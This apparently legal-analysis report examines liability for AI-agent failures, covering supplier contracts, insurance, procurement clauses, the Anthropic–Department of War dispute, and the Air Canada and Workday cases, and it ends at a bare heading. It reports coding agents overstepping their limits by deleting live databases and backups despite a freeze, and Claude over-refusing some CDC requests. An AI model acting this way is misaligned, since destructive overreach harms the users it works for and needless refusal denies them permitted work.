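PocketOS would have had a better argument under Cursor's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers some business customers. Like the standard terms, it makes the customer solely responsible for automatically executed code. But it warrants that the service will perform substantially as its documentation describes, and Crane quotes documentation about "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying a live system. PocketOS could have argued that these guardrails did not work. Cursor could have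 replied that "can stop" describes a feature and doesn't guarantee a result. If PocketOS had switched on automatic execution, Cursor could have pointed that out too.

The same agreement disclaims warranties on behalf of Cursor's "key technology providers", which include the companies whose AI models Cursor uses. The agreement would therefore give Anthropic some protection, even though Anthropic did not sign it. Crane deferred the question of the model's responsibility.

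Cursor's terms required arbitration in April, but since 13 August they have required disputes to go to courts in two Texas counties, with a limit of one year for federal claims and two years for state-law claims. The new clause is written to cover disputes about earlier events too. If it binds PocketOS, the company has until 24 April 2028 to sue for breach of contract, although a judge might refuse to apply the change retroactively. A court case would at least produce a public ruling on who bears this kind of loss.

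### What Railway's terms promised

Crane does not say which of Railway's contracts applied to PocketOS. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), last updated three months before the deletion, shows the terms a large customer could have expected. It makes the customer responsible for making its own backups and for every use of the service that results from the access the customer was given. It also states that the service is not meant to be the only place where data is kept.

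The agreement caps each party's liability at twelve months' payments, but its exclusions would matter more here. They include lost revenue, increased costs and the loss or "recovery of any data". A customer that paid engineers to rebuild a deleted database could therefore receive nothing for their work, even if the bill was below the cap.

Railway promises commercially reasonable safeguards against accidental or unauthorised alteration of customers' data. If it breaks that promise, the customer's only remedy is to notify it, wait up to 30 days for a correction or an acceptable plan, and then end the contract. The agreement also gives credits when the service is unavailable because of a defect. An outage from Friday afternoon to Sunday evening, about 50 hours, would bring availability in a 30-day month down to 93% and earn a credit of one month's fees. But Railway could fairly say that its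 service had been available throughout and had done exactly what was requested.

Customers on cheaper plans accept Railway's *Terms of Service*, which also cap damages. Railway's *Pricing Plans* lists a base fee of $20 a month for the Pro plan. If the cap equals the fees paid over twelve months, a Pro customer that paid only the base fee could recover at most $240.

To escape these limits, an enterprise customer would have to prove fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Under California law, which governs the agreement, gross negligence generally requires an extreme departure from ordinary care. PocketOS could point out that one unconfirmed request deleted both a live database and its backups, while Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to change their minds. It could also quote Cooper's first reply to Crane, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Railway could answer that its documentation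 warned customers that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that customers' automated tools relied on its API to carry out commands immediately. Railway had also kept offsite copies, which would probably defeat a claim of gross negligence because they show that it took some care.

The rental companies were in a weaker position than PocketOS because they had no contract with Cursor or Railway. They could claim against PocketOS under their own agreements with it. If one of them sued Railway instead, the enterprise agreement would require the customer to cover Railway's losses from a claim caused by the customer's negligence, such as leaving a powerful token in an ordinary file. The liability cap does not apply to that duty.

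### Duty and goodwill

| What the supplier did | Did its terms require it? |
|---|---|
| Replit let Lemkin roll back his database | It was a documented feature, but the August 2025 terms disclaim losses from errors |
| Replit refunded Lemkin | Probably not |
| Replit promised to keep its agent away from live data | Probably not |
| Railway restored PocketOS's data from offsite backups | Not under the enterprise agreement, which leaves backups to the customer |
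| Railway added a 48-hour delay to API deletions | No |

Railway would not have owed PocketOS even a refund of its hosting fees. Under Railway's *Refunds* policy, refunds are at the company's sole discretion and are intended for new customers who try the service and decide to leave.

Publicity probably helped both customers more than their contracts did. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and Lemkin had an audience of software founders and investors. Cooper told Leib that Railway takes data very seriously, and the offsite copies support that claim. Still, Crane waited more than a day without an answer, then got his data back half an hour after the chief executive stepped in. A customer with no following might have waited longer and would have had no contractual deadline to cite.

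### A loss of $900,000

Crane did not put a total on PocketOS's loss, so the figures here are invented. Suppose an agent deletes a company's database, and the company spends $150,000 restoring it and loses $750,000 in revenue. The company has paid the agent's supplier $60,000 over the past twelve months. The supplier's terms exclude liability for lost revenue and cap all other liability at twelve months' fees.

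The exclusion bars any claim for the $750,000. The company can still claim the $150,000 if it can prove a breach, but the cap limits recovery to $60,000. That leaves a loss of $840,000, and a cyber policy might pay none of it because no intruder was involved.

Now suppose that the company also has an AI policy with a $50,000 deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears first) and a $500,000 limit, and that the policy covers both restoration and lost revenue. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use a standard formula for such a payment, where S is the loss, D the deductible and C the limit:

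payment = min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Subtracting the $50,000 deductible from a loss of $840,000 leaves $790,000, but the policy limit caps the payment at $500,000, so the company bears the remaining $340,000. The formula also allows for a share of each claim that the policyholder must bear. If that share were 10%, the insurer would pay $450,000 and the company would bear $390,000.

Small differences in the supplier's terms change the result less than the policy does:

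| Terms and insurance | Supplier bears | Insurer bears | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month cap, no AI policy | $60,000 | $0 | $840,000 |
| Twelve-month cap, with the AI policy | $60,000 | $500,000 | $340,000 |
| Six-month cap, as in Cursor's current terms, with the policy | $30,000 | $500,000 | $370,000 |
| Restoration costs excluded too, as in Railway's enterprise agreement, with the policy | $0 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
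| Gross negligence removes the supplier's limits, with the policy | $900,000 | $0 after subrogation | $0 |

Doubling the policy limit to $1 million would help the customer more than doubling the supplier's cap, because the insurer would pay $790,000 and the customer would bear only its $50,000 deductible. But if the policy covered restoration and not lost revenue, the customer would bear at least $750,000 whatever the limit.

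The cap also applies to the insurer's subrogation claim against the supplier. The customer has already collected the $60,000, so nothing is left for the insurer. If the insurer collected the $60,000 first and kept it, its cost would fall to $440,000 and the customer's loss would rise to $400,000. Many American states give the policyholder priority until it has recovered its full loss, though a policy can often change that order. Either way, the supplier pays a total of $60,000, less than 7% of the whole loss.

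So insurance would spread this loss among other policyholders without moving it back to the supplier. An insurer that can recover at most 12% of what it pays has little to gain from suing the supplier. It would do better to check, before the policy starts, whether the agent can delete a live database.

### The limits that would have stopped the deletions

Replit could have prevented the first deletion by giving its agent a separate development database and no access to the live one. It promised such a separation afterwards. A freeze enforced by software would also have worked. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, and the agent could still change data while it was in force.

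Several limits were missing in the PocketOS case, and a few would have been easy to add. Someone could have stopped the command if Cursor had required a person to approve it. The agent might never have found the token if PocketOS had kept it in a secure store instead of a project file. Railway's 48-hour delay would have made the deletion easy to undo, though it would not have blocked the request. Railway extended the delay to its API within days, which suggests it could have done so earlier with little effort.

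Crane says that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one project and one environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Restricting the token this way would have only partly solved the problem. PocketOS wanted it for managing web domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, the token would have needed access to the live environment and could probably have deleted storage there too. A token that could only change domains would have been safer. Among the options Abdelwahab lists, only the login system for outside apps offers such detailed permissions.

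Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Typing "DELETE" into a box would not be enough, because an agent can do that. He argues that instructions to a model are only advice and that the hosting company's systems must enforce the limits. Both incidents support this, though PocketOS could also have protected itself by keeping a recent backup with another company. Railway and PocketOS would each bear part of the loss under the principle in *Delegation Rights* that a loss should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent it.

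None of the contracts specifically required any of these limits. Cursor requires customers who turn on automatic execution to have "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring", which is vague. Railway's enterprise agreement is specific only about the customer's duty to make backups. Backups would have shortened the outage but not prevented the deletion. A single sentence in a contract could require a 48-hour delay on deletions, and the customer could check for the delay in a few minutes by deleting an empty test volume and trying to restore it.

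## Clauses that large companies and governments write in

A bank or government department that spends millions of dollars with a supplier can often refuse the supplier's standard terms and write in its own. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a guide for such buyers by the law firm Mayer Brown, covers contracts with integrators, which build agents into a buyer's existing systems. It assumes the buyer gets the agent software directly from other suppliers. A manufacturer could therefore win strong promises from its integrator and still be bound by another supplier's standard terms for the software that selects which invoices to pay.

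### Eight clauses and how to detect a breach

The table applies eight common additions to an agent that pays invoices. The figures are invented.

| Clause | What the supplier must do | How the buyer could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and permission limits | Block any payment above $10,000 or to a company outside the approved list | Submit a test invoice for $10,001 and compare bank statements with the limits |
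| Human approval above a threshold | Hold every payment over $2,000 until a named employee releases it | Look for payments with no recorded approval |
| Action logs | Record what the agent read, which tools it used and which model version was running | Match the log against the bank's records |
| Audit rights | Open its records and systems to the buyer or an outside auditor | Ask for an audit, since a refusal is itself a breach |
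| Notice of model changes | Announce a new model version 30 days before using it | Check version numbers in the log and rerun the same test invoices every week |
| Incident deadlines | Report a wrong payment or security failure within 24 hours of discovering it | Compare the report with the supplier's internal messages, usually during an audit or lawsuit |
| Higher caps for named harms | Pay up to $1 million for a misdirected payment, instead of a year's fees | Make a valid claim and see whether the supplier pays |
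| Required insurance | Keep $5 million of professional liability cover | Ask the insurer for confirmation each year and read the exclusions |

A spending limit is the easiest of these clauses to test, but it needs careful wording. An agent could pay a $15,000 invoice in two instalments of $7,500 without breaking a limit of $10,000 per payment, so the clause should also limit the daily total for each vendor. Someone must also have the power to change the limits quickly. Mayer Brown recommends that the buyer decide which systems an agent may enter and what it may do there, and that the contract state who can suspend the agent, reduce its authority or return to an earlier version.

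Human approval can become a formality. An employee who releases 400 payments in an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each. The log would show this, but in any dispute the supplier would cite it as evidence of the buyer's own failure.

A buyer relies on logs to check most of the other clauses. Mayer Brown recommends that the buyer have access to the agent's instructions, records of its decisions and tool use, model versions and test results, both during the contract and for a time after it ends. If a payment is missing from the log, the buyer can find it in the bank's records. But many other actions, such as reading a confidential file, may leave no trace outside the supplier's systems, so a buyer is safer receiving daily copies of the log than asking for them after an accident.

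A supplier can't give notice of a model change that it doesn't know about, so it needs its model provider to promise notice too. Deadlines for reporting incidents are harder to enforce because they run from when the supplier discovers the problem, which the buyer can't see. Running them from the error would remove that uncertainty, but it would also penalise the supplier for not reporting in time mistakes that only the buyer could recognise, such as a payment to the wrong one of two similarly named vendors.

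Higher caps, which lawyers call super caps, protect the buyer only as far as the supplier can pay. With a $1 million cap, the manufacturer could recover its whole $400,000 loss instead of $60,000. But if the same fault hit 100 customers, a supplier with a $5 million policy and no other assets could pay each only $50,000. A buyer that negotiates a higher cap should ask how many other customers share the supplier's insurance. It can also make outside certification a condition of purchase, so that some of the checking happens before the contract starts.

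### Paying for a result

Under a software licence, the customer pays for access to the agent and bears most of the risk that it works badly. The customer can instead buy a service with a promised result, as companies do when they hire an outside firm to run payroll. Under that arrangement, the manufacturer would pay for invoices settled correctly and on time, and the provider would choose the software.

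Mayer Brown separates four kinds of promise that such a contract can contain:

| Promise | Example for an invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Implementation | The agent is connected to the accounting system by 1 March |
| Operation | The agent is available 99.5% of the time, and an engineer answers urgent calls within an hour |
| Agent performance | The agent completes 90% of invoices without help and makes an error in no more than one in 1,000 |
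| Business outcome | The average invoice takes three days to pay instead of ten |

The firm warns that if a contract covers only the agent's performance, the company can end up with agents that work but bring it no benefit. For example, an agent might read every invoice correctly while payments still wait a week for a manager's signature.

A breach is easier to prove when the provider has promised a result. Under a service contract, the manufacturer only has to show that errors exceeded the agreed rate, unless the provider can prove an excuse that the contract allows. With a licence, the manufacturer may have to trace an error to its cause and then find a warranty that covers it.

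Proving an error rate takes a lot of data. Mayer Brown recommends acceptance tests that measure performance statistically over an agreed set of cases, because an agent's output varies. Suppose the provider promises at most one error in 1,000 payments, and the manufacturer tests 200 invoices without finding any. If errors are independent, an agent with five times the promised error rate would pass that test 37% of the time (0.995 to the power of 200). Testing 3,000 invoices without finding an error would be much better evidence, because any agent worse than the promised rate would pass less than 5% of the time. Real errors may cluster, for example around one vendor's unusual invoice format, so the test set also needs variety.

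The payment formula needs as much care as the promised result. In one of Mayer Brown's examples, each second cut from the average time a process takes is worth $100 a month to the buyer, and the integrator receives $50 of it. If the process were paying invoices, this formula would encourage the integrator to speed up payments, but also to remove the checks that slow them down. A deduction for each wrong payment would correct the incentive. The integrator will also charge more for a promised result, especially if it must commit before it has examined the buyer's systems.

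### What the supplier does not control

Suppliers object that they can't promise results that depend on the customer's data and systems. An agent can pay the wrong account because the manufacturer's vendor list is out of date, or pay late because the manufacturer's accounting system is down. Mayer Brown adds that an integrator needs the customer to grant access, provide experts, take part in tests and persuade its staff to work differently. The integrator may also have no control over the model, particularly if the customer chose it.

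The firm's answer is to list these dependencies in the contract and attach conditions to them. An integrator that wants to be excused for a missed target must promptly report the customer's failure, explain its effect, limit the damage where reasonable and continue with unaffected work. It must also complete an analysis showing that the failure caused the missed target. This is a fair compromise if the customer has its own copy of the logs. Otherwise the integrator, which benefits from blaming the vendor list, would also control the evidence about it.

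Mayer Brown proposes that responsibility should follow control, much as *Delegation Rights* does. A buyer that insists on a model against the integrator's advice should bear more of the resulting risk. An integrator that chooses the model and configures the agent should answer for failures that reasonable design or monitoring would have prevented. The firm concedes that the principle is often hard to apply because a failure can have several causes.

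An integrator has good reason to object to promising a 20% cut in costs, because the buyer could prevent it by refusing to reorganise its finance department. The same objection is weak when the promise is to block payments above $10,000. If the integrator builds the software that releases payments, it can enforce that limit even when the vendor list is out of date.

### Recommended terms and signed terms

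Mayer Brown's article describes what lawyers recommend, and suppliers may sign something very different. The firm expects integrators to resist broad guarantees about how agents behave. It also suggests that disputes over liability may shape these deals until market standards develop, which implies that there is no standard way to divide liability yet. TermScout's percentages show how often AI contracts contain basic terms such as liability caps and warranties, not how often buyers obtain spending limits or super caps.

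OpenAI's signed April 2026 agreement for United States government buyers kept the twelve-month liability cap. One agreement can't establish a pattern, but this one suggests that suppliers are reluctant to give up their caps, even for very large customers.

It is harder to observe whether a clause is enforced than whether it was signed. A buyer that finds logs missing may just negotiate a discount, and an arbitrator's decision is usually confidential. Governments leave more evidence because they publish their contract templates and sometimes argue contract disputes in open court.

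### The European Union's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template that public bodies can attach to a purchase contract. A city might use it when buying an agent that shortlists job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the clauses largely follow the Act's requirements.

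The template begins with the system itself:

- **Risk management.** The supplier must identify foreseeable harms, such as the rejection of qualified older applicants, and reduce them. The city can ask for the risk assessment and the test results behind it.
- **Data.** The supplier must use suitable training and test data and examine them for bias. A city would need documents or an audit to detect a breach.
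- **Documentation and instructions.** The supplier must provide both, so the city can notice a missing document on delivery.
- **Record-keeping.** The system must log events automatically. The city can process a test application and look for the entry.
- **Transparency and human oversight.** Staff must be able to interpret the agent's output and intervene. The city can check this by asking an employee to overrule the agent during a trial.
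- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The system must reach the levels set in the contract. If the city accepts a vague description of accuracy, it will struggle to prove a shortfall.

Other clauses require the supplier to operate a quality management system, complete the conformity assessment that the Act requires and correct a system that fails to comply. The supplier must also help the city explain individual results, including the main factors and what change in the input would have led to a different outcome. This could help an applicant whom the agent rejected, although the applicant would have to ask the city for the explanation.

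The template also restricts what the supplier may do with the city's data and requires the supplier to cooperate with audits. It leaves payment, governing law and general liability to the main contract. A supplier could therefore accept every duty in the template and still cap its liability at a year's fees. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the accompanying commentary for giving little help with fitting the clauses into the wider contract. He also considers the 2025 revision minor because it mostly updates references to the AI Act.

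The clauses are voluntary. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* reports that they were published on 5 March 2025, after a first draft in September 2023. The document states that it is a working document in progress and not an official Commission position. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also includes a shorter version for systems that are not high-risk, which would suit an invoice agent better. OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026) still described that version as a working document in May 2026.

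Even the shorter version may be too much for simple uses. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* gives the example of a tool that writes marketing text for a department that will check the text and take responsibility for it. For the recruitment agent, however, the full template is useful because the Act's high-risk duties for recruitment now start only in December 2027, and a city that signs the clauses today can enforce many of the same duties as contractual promises.

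IAPP describes the clauses as "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private companies' AI contracts. This refers to their influence on drafting, not to how many signed agreements include them.

### The General Services Administration's clause

On 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US federal government, published a draft clause for its contracts for AI capabilities, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) says GSA could add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones. Contractors would have to disclose any AI system they used to perform the work, and a buyer could check that disclosure against invoices, logs and the contractor's own purchases.

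The March draft covered the sources of AI, intellectual property, use of data, changes to systems and performance, as well as data security, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). The clause would also have overridden a seller's own AI terms, including its commercial licence, and given the government a licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. A supplier that prohibited some lawful uses in its standard terms could have lost that prohibition by selling through GSA.

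GSA replaced the draft on 17 June. As Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains, the new version concerns large language models that process government data. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA retreated from the broad licence and added several protections for contractors:

| Provision in the June draft | Effect on the contractor | Effect on the government |
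|---|---|---|
| Exemption for trade secrets | It can withhold them from the documentation it must supply | Officials may lack information they need to investigate a failure |
| Written notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination for cause | It can save the contract by correcting the problem | An agency may need a separate power to suspend a dangerous agent at once |
| Cap on decommissioning liability | It knows the most it could owe for taking the system out of service | The government bears any cost above the cap |
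| Protection for "Background Data" | It keeps the data it held before the contract | The government can't treat those data as its own |

The clause binds prime contractors, the companies that contract directly with the government. A prime contractor often did not train the model itself, so it would need equivalent promises from its model provider or have to bear the risk of a breach it could neither see nor prevent. Because the June draft is about safeguarding data, an agency that wanted to limit an agent's payments would have to write that limit separately.

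The revised clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described its terms. It would bind a contractor only after GSA had adopted it and put it in that company's contract.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

GSA published its March draft three days after the Department of Defense (now called the Department of War by the government) formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Their dispute was about a similar permission. The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude two uses.

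The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the negotiations. The Department had used Claude through Anthropic's partners under a special usage policy that allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those restrictions in place, Anthropic passed an 18-month security vetting and won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

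In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He signed the formal designations in March.

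Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human supervision, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with Americans' data. The company acknowledged that the Department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to another supplier.

The Department argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which he took as a sign that the company might interfere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department before the designation that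 the company did not object to that use. Thayer (2026) supports the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a military buyer should not have to accept the uncertainty created by a supplier's control over lawful uses.

Michael's account of the real-time call raises the fair contractual objection that an emergency exception is of little use to a commander who must first reach a company executive by phone. The parties could have agreed on exceptions in advance, with a record for later review, but they would still have disagreed about who should define them.

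Anthropic had no practical way to enforce its restrictions. Judge Rita Lin found that they were purely contractual and that the company could neither see the Department's prompts nor alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. If an official had used Claude for prohibited surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower. In this case the supplier, rather than the buyer, needed to audit the other party and had no means to do it.

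A model's training can restrict its users more effectively than a contract can. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. This gives some support to the Department's concern about how future versions might behave. Judge Lin, however, found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously.

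### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and courts reached opposite conclusions about his use of them. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation he had made under a military procurement law. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition, that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. She also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

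The judge protected Anthropic from punishment for refusing the terms, but she did not require the Department to keep buying Claude. She called the Department "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier, and under her ruling it could still lawfully end its contracts.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court applied a broader law from 2018, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an online report that quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but read the law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It also accepted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and reasoned that the Department could not rely on old versions forever.

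The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it believed the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's views on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a national security designation. A supplier that refuses a contract term normally risks losing one sale. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that refuses any term the Department wants can also have its products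 kept out of other contractors' work for the Department.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects to the uncertainty the decision creates for contractors, but CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's own words point to different threats.

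On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a short record, and Anthropic could still lose if the court rehears the case.

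So far Anthropic has kept its two restrictions but lost the customer. Neither court ordered it to accept "all lawful uses", but the September ruling leaves the Department free to exclude Claude from its systems, including those that contractors run. A private buyer, such as a bank, has less power. It can reject a supplier's restrictions and forbid its contractors to use that supplier's agent on the bank's work, but it can't declare the supplier a national security risk.

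Anthropic could also better afford to refuse than most suppliers. It gave the California court evidence that the government's measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A small company that earns most of its income from one large customer would probably sign.

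## Air Canada, Workday and the limits of contract in court

A supplier's liability cap binds the customer that accepted it. Airline passengers and job applicants never accepted it, so the cap does not limit what they can claim. They can't sue for breach of the supplier's contract either, so they have to prove that someone breached some other legal duty.

### The passenger and the chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after flying. It also linked to a page stating that the fare could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week but got no refund, although an Air Canada employee later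 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone false information without taking reasonable care. He found that Air Canada owed its customer that care, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money.

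The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". He called the argument remarkable and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed to the correct rule on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was more reliable than another.

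Air Canada's last defence relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its passengers. Air Canada described those terms but never produced them, so Rivers rejected the defence for lack of proof. Moffatt had not signed a contract with the chatbot's maker but had one with the airline, and a suitable clause in it might have changed the result.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. (The two ticket prices in his decision add up to C$10 more than the total he used, so Moffatt probably received C$10 too little.)

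The decision is weak authority. In a message to other law academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that companies had programmed in advance. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked or how it had tested it. A company that could show careful testing might do better, because the duty is to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that every answer is correct.

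A deployer that loses such a case will usually struggle to pass the cost on. According to Clifford Chance, standard technology contracts give deployers no clear way to recover from their suppliers for some harms, including misleading information given to customers.

### The job applicant and the software supplier

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the recruitment software supplier Workday rather than the employers that used its software. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every employer rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later.

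The federal laws Mobley relied on cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software company is neither. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In this legal sense, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, so the agent here would be Workday, not its software.

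Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent when employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as deciding who gets an interview. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software took part in those decisions and did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way". Lin refused to distinguish between software and a person reading résumés in an office, because earlier courts had looked at which task the employer delegated rather than how the agent performed it.

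At the hearing she tested Workday's position with a hypothetical supplier that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. An employer unaware of the design would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the supplier could not be an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The court decided only that Mobley's allegations were plausible enough to proceed. Workday disputes them, and its spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that the company's tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control.

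### What the May 2025 order covers

In the next major ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let Mobley's age claim proceed for the time being as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The blog lawandkoffee, in *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed*, wrongly describes the ruling as certifying a nationwide class action. That would have been much broader, because a class action for damages normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out.

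The proposed collective consisted of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been denied "employment recommendations". The order did not cover Mobley's race or disability claims. Its sole legal effect was to allow court-approved notices to people who might want to join. Lin applied a lenient standard close to plausibility and made no finding that the software discriminates.

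Lin allowed a collective action because its members share one central question, whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on older applicants. A practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. Workday had objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin replied that the applicants were alike in the way that mattered because all of them allegedly had to compete on unequal terms.

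In July 2025 Lin refused to exclude from the case applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday acquired in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025). In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law does not cover job applicants, HR Dive reports. In July 2026 she denied Workday permission to appeal immediately on the disparate-impact claim, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

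Lin's June 2026 ruling on California law may matter more to other suppliers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under California's employment discrimination law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also let applicants from other states bring claims under that law, because they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

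By September the plaintiffs were also seeking a class action, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) from Columbus' BIN 1230. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday responded on 10 November by opposing the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability and asking Lin to break up the age collective. More than 15,000 people have joined that collective. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

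Workday argues that for most of those people there is no evidence that its AI ever scored or ranked them. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That comparison makes any one rejection weaker evidence that the feature was responsible, but it can't show whether older applicants fared worse overall, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Measuring a disparity would require both applicants' ages and their scores, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. An outsider therefore needs an agent's records as much as a customer does, but has no contract that gives access to them.

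### How far the Workday theory reaches

Lin's reasoning depends on discrimination statutes that mention agents, so it would not help the parts vendor whose payment went to the wrong company. The vendor could still demand its money from the manufacturer, but a negligence claim against the AI agent's supplier would usually fail in the United States, where courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

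Suing the supplier also does not settle who finally pays. A supplier in Workday's position may have an indemnity from its customers, like the one OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires from companies that build applications on its models. It could then try to recover the cost of an applicant's claim from the employer that used the tool. Some American courts have refused to let a company pass on liability for its own discrimination, so the indemnity may protect the supplier less than it appears to.

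### California's bar on blaming the AI

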